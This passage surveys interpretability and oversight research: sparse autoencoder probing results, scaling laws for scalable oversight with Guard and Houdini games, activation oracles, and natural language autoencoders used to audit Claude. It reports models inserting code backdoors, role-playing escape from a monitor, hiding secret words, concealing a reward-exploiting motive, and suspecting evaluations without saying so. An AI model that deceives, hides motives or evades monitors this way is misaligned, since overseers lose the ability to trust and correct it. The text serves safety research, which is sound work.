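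*SynthSAEBench* (2026), published a year later, can test Till's point because it uses artificial activations built from known features. The task is to detect when a given feature is present, so an ideal SAE would make no mistakes. The paper reports an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.88 for the best SAE design and 0.974 for logistic regression. Current SAEs therefore do worse than logistic regression even on a task where an ideal SAE would do better. However, the probes had over a million training samples, so the comparison doesn't cover cases with scarce data, where Kantamneni and Engels had expected SAEs to help.

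Till also thought it unfair to use one layer for every task. The researchers had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. If the model represents some concept cleanly only at another layer, a probe on a few latents loses more performance than one that can use the whole activation. The respondent accepted that this favoured ordinary probes somewhat but expected it to make little difference. The Llama check also used the layer that suited the baselines, so it doesn't settle whether the choice of layer mattered.

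### Google DeepMind lowers its priority

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The team had trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new data. Probes on a few SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well, although the team had predicted they would transfer better.

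Smith and colleagues said their own probing results would not have been enough to change course. They also cited the paper by Kantamneni's team and others' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. The two probing studies used different data but are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool and had found them helpful for cleaning its own data. For example, the team discovered through a latent for question marks that only the harmless prompts included questions. Without that cleaning, the linear probes might have relied on this difference and generalised less well.

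AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cited the decision as evidence that the whole field should get fewer resources. That conclusion goes well beyond what DeepMind's team said, and beyond Kantamneni's results, which concern one method on one kind of task.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing experiments did not really test SAEs. He argued that they tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. He thought a fairer test would be to have people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of those latents. Kantamneni's pruning experiment was similar, but used o1 in place of a person. The gains were small, though the experiment covered only three tasks. A member of the DeepMind team replied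 to Marks that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

### Evidence from 2026

The 113 datasets have become a standard test for new SAEs, as part of a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026) audited the suite's main quality measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found this one the most reliable. Its results varied by only about 0.2% across repeated runs on the same SAE, which Chanin attributes to the large number of datasets and the careful fitting of the probes. But it did not reliably distinguish close variants of one design. The test is also harder to do well on than SAEBench's older probing test, which has five datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a new design that beat earlier SAEs on the older test, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

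A high score may not even show that an SAE has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with key parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones when a probe could use only the best latent. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The experiment used five types of concept, so it doesn't show how partly random SAEs would do on the larger collection.

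Another 2026 paper, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, is more favorable to the idea behind SAEs. It finds that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions, but sparse coding succeeds in the paper's example. Sparse coding searches for the best few latents separately for each activation, whereas an SAE uses one trained encoder for all of them. If this result holds for language models, the problem may be the encoder, and sparse features could still be useful in the way originally hoped.

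The case for using SAEs to discover concepts has also grown stronger. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) accepts that SAEs do worse than baselines on concepts researchers can already name, but recommends them for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe if the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable set of features would help with many questions.

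*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports mixed results for SAEs in a particle physics model. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE latent passed the researchers' tests for that task. But the SAE learned separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity without labels, whereas PCA merged the two into one direction.

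## Overseeing stronger models, at MIT and at Anthropic

American regulators require that a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage stay below one in ten thousand per year. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards a similar estimate of the chance that AI oversight fails. Engels, Baek and Kantamneni contributed equally to the paper.

### Oversight as a game

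The researchers modelled oversight as a game between two language models. The Guard is the overseer and is usually the less capable of the two. Houdini is the model that tries to get past it. They paired the models with each other in both roles, recorded how often each Guard won, and gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. An Elo rating is a skill score, familiar from chess, from which the chance of a win follows:

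P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Here *E*_G is the Guard's rating and *E*_H is Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. To measure general ability, the researchers used each model's score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected skill to be flat at first, then rise with general ability, then flatten again. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so more intelligence wouldn't help them. Between the flat parts, they assumed a straight line. They tested the idea on a counting game in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings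 roughly followed the expected curve, with some scatter among the weaker models.

The four oversight games were less tidy:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) discuss and vote to find the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks a winner from the transcript.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides unwanted behaviour in a program, and the Guard inspects the program for it.
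- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but not better Houdinis. In Mafia they improved in both roles, but faster as Guards. Backdoor Code was more worrying, because Houdini's rating climbed steeply while the Guard's hardly moved. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. Engels and colleagues concluded that a good oversight procedure should favour the overseer from the start, and that extra intelligence should help the overseer more than the adversary.

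### Overseeing in steps

If the gap in ability is too large for one Guard, several smaller steps may work better. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one. Each step is easier than the full jump, but all of them have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the target model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that the game favours Guards so strongly that the target, playing Houdini, has the same game rating as the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard wins 50% of the time. With an intermediate model 200 points above the first Guard, Houdini's rating is 200 points below the Guard's in each of the two contests, so the Guard wins each contest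 76% of the time and both 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). Two steps are best, because with three, each succeeds 82% of the time but all three succeed only 56% of the time.

The benefit of extra steps depends on the Guard's advantage. In the researchers' calculations, if Houdini has the advantage over a Guard of equal general ability, a single step is best, and extra steps only add chances to fail.

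The researchers used the lines they had fitted to the four games, and the best number of steps for each, to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. The estimates fall as the gap grows.

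All four numbers are extrapolations. The weakest model in the study had a Chatbot Arena score of 1103 and the strongest 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed that skill would not level off, although in their own theory it eventually does.

They acknowledged other limits. Chatbot Arena scores are an imperfect measure of ability because they partly reflect which answers people like. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The backdoors were often obvious to humans. In practice, the steps of nested oversight may also depend on each other, so that one mistake makes the next more likely. A further gap in the idea of nesting is that a Guard can win one of these games by stopping or catching Houdini once, without making Houdini trustworthy enough to be the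 next Guard.

Engels and colleagues also proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If society repeatedly ran a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds. They thought researchers could use their framework to estimate the constant once it was applied to realistic settings, such as the training of models. They did not offer the results of the four games as an estimate.

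### Putting questions to activations

The Guards in these games could judge Houdini only by its words and actions. At Anthropic, Kantamneni has worked on tools that would also let an overseer read a model's activations in plain English.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen led the project, and Kantamneni, Kit Fraser-Taliente and Euan Ong ran all the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5. An activation oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers rescale an activation from the target model and add it to the oracle's residual stream. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of tasks that included answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words near a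 given activation.

One test used models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle only activations from a sentence containing the person's name. It answered 35% of questions correctly for Haiku and about 14% for the open models. More varied training data helped with the open models but made no clear difference with Haiku.

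Karvonen and colleagues warned that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when their confidence is low. Arya Jakkli and two of Kantamneni's former mentors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, found support for this warning when they tried the publicly released oracles on safety tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles made things up when pressed for specifics. An oracle can also recover the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could, which explains many of the apparent successes.

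Part of this criticism may have been too harsh. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Karvonen and Nanda, found that some oracles answer "No" to almost every question. On a test for sycophancy, this meant accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but the probabilities the oracle assigned to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Better training data made the oracles less vague and less likely to hallucinate, though they still hallucinated frequently.

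An overseer would also want to know when to believe an oracle's answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that they were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking an oracle for its confidence as a number was useless for judging whether its answer was right, but asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better.

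*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports a stranger failure. Oracles trained on models that were hiding a word could be worse at naming it than ordinary oracles, although this training should have made them specialists. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a model hiding that word named it only 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside the specialised oracle, which had apparently learned not to say it.

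### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente invented the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which, unlike an activation oracle, works without being given a question. It learns mainly from the activations themselves, whereas training an oracle requires examples with known answers. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design at about the same time.

An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser, *V*, receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

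‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

This error is the same as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, except that English text replaces the latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original activation.

The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early experiments some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarised what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. An NLA typically accounted for 30%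 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60% to 80% after full training. A score of 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation.

To check whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

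The researchers also tested whether an explanation reflects something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with a mouse or a house. Kantamneni and Tegmark had sought the same kind of evidence for the helix, but this result was less reliable.

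### Findings from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

The most persuasive case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Four other conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, showed the same early references to the language of the reply. These explanations led the team to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

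It is harder to confirm what an NLA indicates about a model's beliefs. Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, and the model may not mention its suspicion. For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of Claude's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

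We can't observe whether Claude truly believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect that belief. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. Altering Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measured awareness in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages mean little. They depend on the choice of 50 tokens, and in a test about blackmail the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it. On SWE-bench, some explanations named the benchmark, which might reflect recognition of a familiar format more than suspicion.

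The team ran a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive they already knew. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor succeeded if it identified this motive as the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

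This fits Kantamneni's earlier disappointing results with sparse autoencoders as probes, but the comparison was not quite even. The team trained both tools on generic text, yet the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation and so inherited its knowledge of the motive. The layer also mattered, since NLAs at a later layer did not mention the motive. When the auditor could search only the first part of the training data, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

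### False details and cost

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, since such claims were more often true. But these checks concern what is in the text, and a false claim about what the model was thinking would be much harder to catch.

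Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Kantamneni had encountered a similar problem earlier, when sparse autoencoders with better reconstructions did not make better probes.

An independent experiment from the MATS programme, described in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, shows that an NLA can explain most of the variance in a model's activations even when few of its claims are true. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and for one they asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with falsehoods. After training, that NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost the same as the 70% for a normally trained one, although a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims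 as true. For the normal NLA, 7.6% of claims were rated true, down from 21% after the warm start.

The researchers attributed this to the last word of the text, which even Claude's false summaries usually quoted correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of the normal summaries, the one about the last token, explained 67% of the variance, so most of the score may come from a small part of each summary. Reassuringly, when the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, training soon removed it. Their NLAs were far less accurate than Anthropic's, so the figures may not apply to Claude, but the objection to using reconstruction as evidence of truth still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

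Researchers have not settled whether training makes the falsehoods worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Claude. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details.

The computation NLAs require is a more practical obstacle. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the warm start. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. For transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, covering every token's activation becomes impractical, so an overseer has to choose which ones to read.

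Bazzani and Mossing (2026) worked on several of these problems in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Dan Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper, so this is not an independent test. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and from earlier tokens, and briefly rewarded it for true claims at the end of training. This made the explanations more accurate, whereas rewarding true claims throughout training had mostly made them vaguer. They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful for some auditing tasks while its reconstructions keep improving.

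In their tests, Qwen3-8B guessed a book's historical period, or a writer's age or native language, more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text. This suggests that activations contain knowledge the model can't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with the explanations, so an overseer with access to a strong model may gain less from an NLA than one without.

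Kantamneni has since helped test NLAs against that kind of baseline. In August 2026, he, Karvonen, Ong and Sam Marks published a study of whether explanations help predict when changing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that, in this study, NLAs and several other methods that read activations did no better than a baseline that used only the transcript. Their own improvements to NLAs did not help with the similar problem of detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.
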